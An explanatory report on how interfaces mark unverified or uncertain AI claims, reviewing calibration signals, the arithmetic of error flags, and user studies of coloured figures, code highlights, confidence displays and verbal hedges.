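# Making unverified AI claims look different from verified ones in interfaces

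## What an interface can mark, and how to tell whether the mark works

Chatbots and AI search summaries run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and compose answers one word or word fragment at a time. Their prose is equally fluent whether or not evidence supports a given sentence. Companies and researchers have tried to help readers judge the claims by adding source links, percentages, coloured highlights and warnings, or by withholding doubtful text. A *mark* is any visible sign of a claim's status. A mark works if people decide better when the AI system is wrong and no worse when it is right, which is harder to achieve and measure than it sounds.

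Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though they linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times report. A short answer containing this error might read, "The Classical Music Hall of Fame has inducted musicians since 1998. It has no record of inducting Yo-Yo Ma." The website supports the date and contradicts the statement about Ma, but both sentences appear in the same type and with the same assurance.

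### Four properties of a claim

A green tick beside a sentence could mean that the sentence is true, that somebody has verified it, that it is grounded in a source, or that the system stated it with confidence. Readers are likely to assume it means the sentence is true, which designers can rarely guarantee.

Whether a claim is true depends only on the world. A claim is verified when a person or program has checked it against evidence by a stated method, so verification is only as good as the method. A claim is grounded when an identified source supports it, but sources are sometimes wrong, and a claim can be true without one. The model's confidence is how strongly its own numbers or words favour the claim.

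Another answer from the same newspaper report shows that a false claim can match text in a source it cites. AI Overviews stated flatly that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The answer had three source links, meaning links from a claim to the documents that are supposed to support it. One led to a Facebook page with no opening date, one to a travel blog with inexact information, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A search for "1987" in the Wikipedia page would have found the false date. The Facebook link made the claim *misgrounded*, the term for a claim that cites a real source which does not support it.

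At a newspaper's request, the AI company Oumi measured truth and grounding separately. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 Google AI Overviews from early 2026 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The other 52% gave the correct answer along with at least one unsupported claim, so a reader who rejected every summary containing such a claim would have rejected more than half of the correct answers. Correctness was judged only on the question asked, whereas support was judged on every claim in the summary, including any extra facts. On 158 questions that Oumi ran both before and after Google changed the underlying model, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

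### Five signals a program can use

An interface has to base its marks on signals it can compute, because no program can tell whether a sentence is true from its wording alone. The signals that are easiest to obtain come from the model itself.

A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment, or token, that it produces. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) turns these probabilities into an uncertainty score for each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, converting the average back into a probability and subtracting that from one. If the tokens "un", "certain" and "ty" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word would get an average of about 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.29. The score measures how predictable the wording was, so a true claim that could be phrased many ways can get a high uncertainty score, and a popular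 misconception can get a low one. The score is also hard to compute for many proprietary models, because their token probabilities are not public (*Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, 2025).

A simpler method is to ask the model for a confidence score along with its answer, which anyone with access to the chatbot can do. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model may score the answer it was already likely to give without comparing it with others. One remedy is to request two candidate answers with a probability for each. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that current methods often remain overconfident even on incorrect answers, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that prompting alone does not consistently remove the problem. A stated score also won't reliably reflect what is missing from the training data, such as a change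 in the law last month.

A program can also put the same question to the model many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Nine matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.9. A further step groups the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as one answer, typically by testing whether each reply implies the other. Earlier research, which *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, found that agreement across answers is often better calibrated than directly stated confidence. The method is good at exposing guesses, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time, and ten answers cost roughly ten times as much as one. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*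 records a handful of clear inconsistencies, which repetition would catch, but also outdated information presented as current, which chatbots may repeat consistently.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims with that confidence are right. If a system attaches "80%" to a thousand claims and about 800 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Researchers disagree about which signal works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists separate studies that favour stated scores, token probabilities and agreement, and shows that the best signal can change with the way of measuring, even on the same answers. A mark also has to separate right claims from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. Had Google printed "91% likely to be correct" on every AI Overview in Oumi's test, the figure would have been calibrated overall but useless for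 choosing which ones to check.

The remaining signals come from documents, so they concern grounding. In one method, a second model compares each claim with retrieved text, meaning passages that the system fetched from the web or a database. Oumi used this method, with labels that included "inferred" and "embellishment" as well as plain support. Such a checker passes a false claim if the source contains the same falsehood, and it cannot find support in a page that the system did not retrieve. It also sometimes misjudges whether a source supports a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two models used titles and abstracts to judge whether 4,649 citations of real papers and trial records supported the claims in answers to biomedical questions. One model judged that 15.9% did not and the other 10.6%, and both figures could be wrong.

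Exact character matching leaves less room for judgement. The system must supply a quotation, and a simple program checks whether those characters occur in the source. This catches invented quotations with near certainty, but it does not show whether a real quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports a test on clinical claims in which, under strict judging, the quotations that passed the match fully supported the claim between 36% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. Matching also cannot verify an accurate paraphrase, because there is no quotation to match.

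### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good checker's flags are often wrong. Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and that a checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. It flags 80 wrong claims and 90 right ones, so only 47% of its 170 flags are on wrong claims. The other 90 are *false flags*, or warnings on correct claims. The checker also leaves 20 wrong claims unflagged, and these *missed errors* make up 2.4% of the 830 unflagged claims.

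Now improve the model, so that only 20 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, and leave the checker as it was.

| | 100 wrong in 1,000 | 20 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 | 16 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Missed errors | 20 | 4 |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 2.4% | 0.5% |

Six in seven flagged claims are now correct. The checker is as accurate as before, but it has fewer errors to find and more correct claims to flag by mistake. The odds that a flagged claim is wrong equal the odds that any claim is wrong, multiplied by the catch rate divided by the false-flag rate. This checker multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9 with the weaker model and from 1:49 to 8:49 with the better one. To keep 47% of its flags on wrong claims, the checker would have to cut its false-flag rate from 10% to below 2%. The example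 also assumes a steady catch rate, which is generous because the errors that survive in a better model may well be the ones that look most like facts.

People tend to start ignoring flags when most are false alarms, and they may take a missing flag as approval, so both columns of the table carry a risk.

Real checkers can be less accurate than the imaginary one. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined AI systems' claims that an existing paper closely matched a research question. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of 26 wrong claims, about 81%, but also 3 of 12 correct ones. The sample is small, and most rejections in it were correct because most of the claims were wrong. At the same rates, if only one claim in ten were wrong, about 26% of rejections would be correct.

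How often current systems are wrong varies a great deal with the task. Before the American midterm elections, a study of seven chatbots found that 13.9% of their October answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. NPR reported the figures, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays. The imaginary checker, applied to those answers, would be right in a little over half of its flags. When models name software packages for programmers to install, by contrast, they invent between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), and the checker's flags would be right less than a third of the time. (For package names, of course, a lookup in the official registry would do better than any estimate.)

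Unsupported claims are more common. In Oumi's test, a third of the claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that each question was a difficult one that at least one AI model had failed. AI Overviews probably do better on ordinary searches.

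The newest models also leave more questions unanswered where older ones guessed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of difficult factual recall, reports a top accuracy of 68% and a lowest "hallucination rate" of 4%, the latter for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 4% of these and a partial answer or none to the rest. This is good for readers, and it moves any flagging system towards the right-hand column of the table.

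### Over-reliance and the standing notice

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Interfaces usually try to prevent it with a line of small print, such as the one under each Google AI Overview: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept incorrect answers uncritically even though all the major platforms display such warnings.

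One should expect little from a notice that appears under every answer, because in terms of the flagging arithmetic it is a checker that flags everything. It catches all the wrong claims but also falsely flags all the right ones, so its presence does not change the odds that any given claim is wrong. A reader who follows it must check all 1,000 claims to find the 100 errors, whereas a reader using the imperfect checker above would find 80 of them in 170 checks. Almost nobody will check 1,000 claims, and the notice doesn't show where to start.

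### The standard of success

A useful test of a mark gives people the same AI answers with and without it, and records how often their final decisions are correct, separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Separate results are needed because a mark that makes people accept less wrong advice can easily make them reject more correct advice, and the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines rejecting correct advice as *under-reliance*.

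Suppose that, without a mark, readers accept 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A new warning colour makes them warier of all answers, so they now accept 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Count accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as good decisions. In an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time, the colour raises good decisions from 57.5% to 72.5%. In a product whose answers are right 91% of the time, the same change in behaviour lowers good decisions from about 88% to about 83%. The colour increases good decisions only if the AI is wrong more than one time in five. Experimenters often use an even split because they need enough errors to study; Villavicencio and colleagues gave their participants four correct answers and four incorrect ones. A single pooled score from such a design is a poor guide to everyday use, but anyone can use separate scores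 for right and wrong answers to work out the result for a different error rate.

When a study reports the accuracy of people's final decisions, that is a better measure than how often they accept the AI's answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong answer. Agreement with the AI can also be misleading, because a person may already have held the same view. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore records each person's decision before showing the AI's recommendation, and looks only at cases where the two differ. In those cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that they don't switch to.

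Trust ratings cannot replace these measures. A participant who moves from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale after seeing source links has reported more trust in the system as a whole. The rating does not show whether the extra trust goes to right answers, which is a gain, or to wrong ones, which is over-reliance. Preference ratings have the same defect, because people may like a tidy row of links that they never open.

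## Colouring doubtful figures in an AI shopping assistant

Researchers at Microsoft tested a coloured mark using choices that had a right answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a city delivery service and choosing between pairs of sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Cargo space meant the space behind the driver with all the other seats folded down. Each choice therefore depended on two published measurements per vehicle.

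### What people did when the assistant was wrong

The first experiment, in spring 2023, had 90 participants and five pairs of vehicles. Some participants used an ordinary search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The others used an AI search tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered in plain sentences without links. On the first four pairs, the AI tool was usually right, and its users chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for search engine users. That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI tool's users took about half as long.

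The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers had found in advance that GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. Accuracy on this pair was 93% with ordinary search and 47% with the AI tool.

According to the query logs, 24 of the 51 people with the AI tool (47%) received a right answer, and all of them chose the right vehicle. The other 27 received a wrong answer and all chose the wrong vehicle. None of those 27 rephrased the question or looked up a measurement to check the answer. Most of those who went wrong after one query had pasted in the whole question, whereas the 11 people who made four or more queries all got accurate figures. In the survey afterwards, AI tool users rated their results as reliable as search engine users rated theirs, so the errors seem to have gone unnoticed.

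### Red figures and second questions

For the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use the AI tool with three pairs of vehicles, and varied only the colour of the measurements in its answers. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a token probability of 50% or less. A third saw the same measurements in red and all others in green. The program used the probability of only one token per measurement, so for "47.2" it used the probability of "47" and ignored the decimal. The researchers had piloted schemes with more than two colours, which worked less well.

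The first two pairs were again easy for the model and the third was hard. Accuracy was high and similar in all three groups on the easy pairs, but it differed between the groups on the hard pair.

| | No colour | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on the hard pair | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average queries on the hard pair | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated reliability of results (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
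| Rated search experience (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

By the standard set out earlier, the colours succeeded, because people decided better when the AI was wrong and about as well when it was right. The success is limited, though. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the colours were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from choosing between the two vehicles at random. The group without colour did much worse than chance because they followed the wrong answer. The two coloured groups differed by about two people, too few to show whether it is better to mark only doubtful figures or both kinds.

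Colour worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. In the group without colour, 19 people began by asking the assistant to compare the two vehicles directly. Only 2 of them asked a meaningful follow-up on either of the last two pairs, even though the first answer was right for one pair and wrong for the other. Among people in the coloured groups who began the same way, 5 of 24 (21%) asked a follow-up on the second pair, where the answer was right. On the third pair, where it was wrong, 15 of 31 (48%) did, though the other 16 still did not.

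The extra questions took time. Both coloured groups were slower on the hard pair, and the group with green figures was also slower on the easy pairs. In ordinary use, most of the extra questions would be unnecessary. If one first answer in ten were wrong, users following up at the same rates would question about 5 wrong answers and 19 right ones in every 100 searches. This much unnecessary checking is reasonable when a second question takes a few seconds, but not when each check takes an afternoon in a library.

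### How far the result carries

The colours in this experiment were largely right because the researchers arranged it. They put the true measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one on the third pair. The model therefore gave correct figures with high token probabilities almost throughout, but on that query it often gave wrong figures with low probabilities. This is a sound test of whether people respond to a good warning, but it doesn't show how often token probabilities would produce one in a product, where there would be more false flags and missed errors.

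The arrangement also meant that asking again worked, because the second query on the third pair drew on the true figures. A real assistant may repeat its mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models get larger, inconsistent errors become much rarer, but repeated errors stay as common or become more common. All four types of error detector in that study struggled with repeated errors. The first shopping experiment is a little more encouraging. Its model had no true figures to draw on, yet the people who asked four or more questions got accurate answers, so splitting up a question may help even when repeating it would not.

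Green is the riskier colour to copy. Under the 50% rule, a figure with a probability of 51% turns green, and even with perfect calibration nearly half the figures at that level would be wrong. This problem was hidden in the experiment because most of the green figures came from the researchers' own list. Green also implies that a figure has been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual stretches of text, warns that readers may assume the unmarked part of an answer has been checked, and advises designers to avoid visual conventions that imply this.

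Vehicle measurements are also unusually easy to mark. A car has one length, so if a model's probability is split between 181 and 183 inches, the doubt concerns the fact itself. In prose, the probability may be split between two wordings of the same claim. The shoppers also had only a few figures to look at, each directly relevant to their choice. Someone reading a two-page answer about a tenancy dispute has dozens of claims to weigh, and no single number answers the question.

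Even with numbers, errors don't always have low token probabilities. The 4Runner mistake in the first experiment was a real measurement of the wrong thing, and a model can give such a figure a high probability. GPT-3.5 did not expose its token probabilities, so nobody knows whether the interface would have coloured the figure red.

A larger experiment found much less benefit. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on logic questions from the American law school admission test and on the number of beans in a photographed jar. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice. Some saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, some with a disclaimer, and some as hints from which they had to work out the answer. Of the three treatments, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it worsened people's opinions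 of the advice.

The most likely reason for the difference is that these participants could do little about a highlighted word. The advice was written in advance, so they could not question the model further, and the researchers had deliberately picked problems that a web search would not solve. In the shopping tool, by contrast, a red figure appeared next to a search box. The disclaimer did better than the flagging arithmetic would suggest, since it was the only treatment that helped people tell when to rely on the advice, though only on the logic questions.

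### Whether current products expose the probabilities

Spatharioti and colleagues had to go back from GPT-3.5 to the older GPT-3 for their second experiment because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for the newer model. Developers who want to copy the design today face a similar obstacle.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that software must not request token probabilities when a model reasons (works through a problem before answering). Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Programs written for OpenAI's models can use Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, through Anthropic's compatibility layer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for token probabilities as "ignored" and the corresponding response field as "always empty".

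Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform and recommended them for building more reliable applications. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence from later models was a fault. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return the probabilities.

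The companies still have the probabilities, and anyone who runs a downloadable model can read them too. An independent firm that builds a shopping assistant on one of the leading models generally cannot. It would have to use another signal, such as agreement across repeated answers, and no one has shown that the 50% rule would work as well with those signals. The probabilities may also be poorly calibrated, and Spatharioti and colleagues note that training a model on people's preferences between answers can make calibration worse.

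### Why improbable code is often correct

Programmers seem to be ideal users of such highlights, because they can run code and see whether it works. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python exercises. Each came with a flawed solution from Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Every programmer did one exercise without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had given the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer would probably edit.

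To predict the edits, the researchers had earlier asked other programmers, six per exercise, to correct the same solutions. They highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. They then set the token probability threshold so that the two methods coloured almost the same amount of text, 203 and 205 characters across the three exercises. Any difference in usefulness would therefore come from which text was coloured.

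| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the token-probability highlights, and rated them more useful. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that either kind of highlight leads to better code. The time limit also made the results harder to interpret, because 70% of programmers ran out of time both without highlights and with token-probability highlights, compared with 44% with likely-edit highlights.

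The exercises show why the two signals highlight different parts of the code. One exercise was to write a function that converts a number to base 7. The Codex solution was nearly correct but added a stray "0" to every result. The token-probability method highlighted "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct, but not the "0". The edit method highlighted only the "0".

In code, as in prose, token probability is low where the text could continue in several ways. This happens at the start of a new statement, at a comparison operator, and especially at a new variable name. A programmer can call a running total "total", "sum" or "result", so each name has a modest probability even though none is a mistake.

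Errors can be very predictable. In a Python exercise on prime factors, Codex wrote code in the style of Ruby, a language that closes each block with the word "end". Python has no such keyword, so every "end" was an error. But after several lines of Ruby, "end" is likely to come next, so the token-probability method left it unmarked. The edit method marked it because programmers had to remove it to make the code run.

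Highlighting had a larger effect when it marked the tokens programmers were likely to edit than when it marked low-probability tokens. Programmers left 35% of the likely edits unchanged with highlights and 54% without them. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 74% and 77%. One participant who saw the token-probability highlights complained that they appeared every two or three lines and were noise, "so I completely ignored it". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* describes a later experiment in which word-level uncertainty marks even increased people's agreement with the AI.

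The edit method had a large advantage, however, because it was based on people's corrections to the same solutions used in the test. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case and suggest that companies could train a general version on records of how programmers edit AI-written code. That version would learn to mark only the mistakes programmers notice, though they most need help with the ones they miss. It would also learn to mark code that programmers change only as a matter of taste, such as a variable name.

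Gros and Devanbu (2025) worked around part of this problem in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*. They ran AI-written programs against hidden tests and had stronger models repair the failures with as few changes as possible. They used the repaired tokens as examples of errors, whether or not a person would have spotted them. A small program trained on these examples could estimate which lines needed repair, even in code from much larger models. Its skill score was about 0.2, where 0 means no better than predicting the average error rate for every line and 1 means perfect prediction. Its estimates are therefore informative, but much less accurate than the near-perfect highlights that the 30 programmers saw.

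Highlights cannot mark something that is missing. The base 7 solution also failed to handle one special case, which the supplied tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who had the likely-edit highlights on this exercise removed the "0" but submitted the code without handling that case. Programmers in the other groups made the same mistake about as often, but those with likely-edit highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with token-probability highlights. The samples are tiny, but several participants said in interviews that they had assumed unhighlighted code was correct, which would explain the faster submissions.

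### Preferring colour and deciding well

People often say they like coloured answers. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 208 IBM employees saw a question, an AI-style answer and a source text they were to assume was accurate. One question was about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. Participants first saw the answer plain, then in six versions marked to show how well each part matched the source. These versions coloured every phrase or word from red to green, coloured only the poorly supported parts, or added numerical scores.

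Participants liked the version with every phrase coloured best. With this design, average trust in the AI system rose from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment, and from 2.8 to 3.7 in a second, which used questions about medicine and human resources. Participants also rated the answer's accuracy as easier to judge with this design than with plain text, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

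None of this shows that colour helped anyone find an error. Participants did not have to pick out the false statements or make a decision based on the answer. They rated its accuracy only once, before they saw any colour, so the study could not measure whether colour changed their judgement. The plain version also always came first, so they knew the text better by the time they rated the coloured versions.

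The scores behind the colours were close to ideal as well. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned them by hand. In the second, they introduced errors into a correct answer and had a program measure how much each phrase differed from the original. A working product has no correct answer to compare with, so it couldn't score phrases this way.

Do and colleagues found that the rise in trust came from people who had rated the plain answer as inaccurate, and that trust fell among the few who had thought it accurate. They suggest that the colours may have brought trust closer to what the system deserved. But these changes could also have happened without the colours, because people who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Either way, a rise in average trust is an odd reason to recommend the design, since the answers shown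 contained errors throughout.

The car shoppers made twice as many correct choices on the hard pair with the coloured tool as with the plain one, but they rated it slightly lower for both reliability and experience, by margins that could be chance. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might well have removed the colours.

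## Showing confidence on answers to medical questions

Medical answers are harder to mark than the few measurements a car shopper needs, which a designer can colour one by one. A medical answer usually runs to several sentences, which may not all be equally reliable. A confidence display could cover the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Villavicencio and colleagues compared all three in a study of 192 American adults, nearly all graduates and none in a medical job.

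Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug spironolactone for treating acne. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written an answer to each question in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. One wrong answer was that the FDA had approved spironolactone for acne. A source listed under that answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", where "off-label" means outside the approved uses. Participants could open the sources or search Google from a panel on the same page.

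### Three ways to score an answer

Everyone read the same answers, but four groups of 48 people saw different displays. One group saw no confidence information. Another saw a red bar showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The researchers got this score by asking the model to include a figure from 0% to 100% with its answer. The score for the spironolactone answer was 55%.

A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning. The model split each answer into a central claim and a list of arguments, labelled each argument as supporting or attacking the claim, and gave the claim and every argument an uncertainty score. A method from earlier research then adjusted the scores so that the central claim's score reflected the arguments for and against it.

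The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading where the model's token probabilities were lower. They could hover over a word to see its exact score, or move a slider to keep only the most uncertain words red.

The displays therefore differed in the source of their scores as well as in their level of detail. The whole-answer and step scores were the model's ratings of its own confidence, while the shading came from probabilities it produced as it wrote. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic because each level of detail calls for its own method, but it means the experiment cannot show whether detail alone caused a difference.

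### More agreement, fewer clicks and no gain in accuracy

| | No display | Whole-answer score | Step scores | Word shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Correct answers overall | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Link clicks per 100 questions, AI right / wrong | 39 / 85 | 48 / 67 | 20 / 37 | 38 / 61 |
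| Web searches per 100 questions, AI right / wrong | 27 / 33 | 22 / 33 | 15 / 32 | 35 / 37 |

No display made people better at rejecting wrong answers, and the differences in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. The whole-answer and step scores made people less sure of their own answers without making them more accurate.

Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, a statistically significant increase. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. If a product were right nine times out of ten, people who behaved this way would make more good decisions with the shading than without it. But a banner urging them to trust the product would have the same effect, and neither would help them find errors.

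Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the text around it. That fits the earlier coding experiment, in which several programmers assumed that unhighlighted code was correct. Some participants used the shading as a guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

The step scores left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper's figures for link clicks conflict. In one passage, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions with step scores and on 55.7% with no display. In a later passage, the step-score figures are 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, both too low to average 31.8%. The corresponding figures in the paper's table are 20.2 and 36.6, against 39.3 and 85.1 with no display. These are labeled as percentages, but their margins of error are much too wide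 for yes-or-no data, and the one around 85.1 extends to 103.3. They are probably clicks per 100 questions, and the table above treats them that way. In both the first passage and the paper's table, people with step scores clicked roughly half as often as people with no display.

Much of that drop came on wrong answers, where a click was most likely to be useful. Web searches changed in a better way, falling from 27 to 15 per 100 questions when the AI was right and hardly at all when it was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people treated the diagram itself as a check. One participant who saw it said there was no need to verify anything because the AI tool had summarised all the key information.

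### Why accuracy stayed flat

Villavicencio and colleagues offer two explanations: models often give overconfident scores, and the questions were deliberately hard.

Overconfidence does not explain the results for the whole-answer scores very well. The uncertainty shown on the four wrong answers was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%. On three of the right answers it was 52%, 21% and 7%. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairings of these wrong and right answers. The scores are strange as probabilities, because a model that is 87% uncertain of a "no" ought to answer "yes". But a participant who took them literally and reversed every answer with uncertainty above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right (71%). The group that saw the scores averaged 62% across all eight questions. With so few questions this proves little, but the scores seem to have held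 more information than participants used. Several participants complained that they did not know how the system had worked out its certainty. Overconfidence may still explain the results for the other two displays.

The difficulty of the questions is a better explanation, though an earlier experiment casts doubt on it too. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested 404 people on eight yes-or-no questions adapted from the same medical dataset. Participants who had no AI system but could use the internet freely got 74% right and took about a minute and a half per question, so an ordinary person with a search engine can usually answer questions of this kind. People searched less when they saw an AI answer. Participants without the AI reported using their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for those who saw plain AI answers.

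Villavicencio and colleagues might also have missed a modest improvement. They chose a sample size that could detect a doubling of the odds of an outcome, which for accuracy would mean a rise from 66% to about 79%. Their participants were also wary from the start. Many in the group with no display checked answers because they already knew that chatbots make mistakes, and the search panel beside each answer may have encouraged them to check. A confidence display therefore had less room to help them than it might have with a hurried reader on a phone.

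### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A system can also express doubt in ordinary words. Kim and colleagues took answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong, and showed them to three groups. The first group saw the answers unchanged. The second saw half of the answers open with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The third saw half open with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

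| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct answers | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes could be due to chance.

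These hedges did not indicate whether an answer was right, because Kim and colleagues had placed them at random. If people had just rejected hedged answers more often, they would have lost one right answer for every wrong answer they avoided, and accuracy would have stayed at 64%. Accuracy rose because people became more selective, probably by checking answers. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A separate analysis of right and wrong answers attributed the gain to lower over-reliance, although some over-reliance remained.

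However, the hedges did little to direct attention to particular answers. People in the first-person group got 76% of the hedged questions right and 74% of the unhedged ones, so an occasional "I'm not sure" seems to have made them more careful throughout. That helped a lot with a system that was wrong half the time, but it only brought them back to about the same accuracy as people who had no AI. With a system that is usually right, random hedging would mostly waste time.

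Small changes in wording can affect how much people rely on an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* compared hedges that differed mainly in who was doubtful. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) covers many more phrases, including confident ones, in a trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Some of the surprising gap between "sure" and "confident" may be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

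First-person hedges worked best, but people who saw them were significantly less willing to use the system than people in either of the other AI groups. This gives companies a reason to avoid these hedges.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A hedge could be more useful if it appeared only when there was reason to doubt the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 people and three models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the probability the model assigned to its answer.

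To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgement 100%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%, so the explanations left out useful information the models had about their own errors.

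The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each version went to some participants regardless of the model's probability, but the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched that probability. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 65% and "sure" above 75%. On these ratings, people scored 65% to 69%, which closed about a third of the gap for PaLM 2, half for GPT-4o-mini and two-thirds for GPT-3.5.

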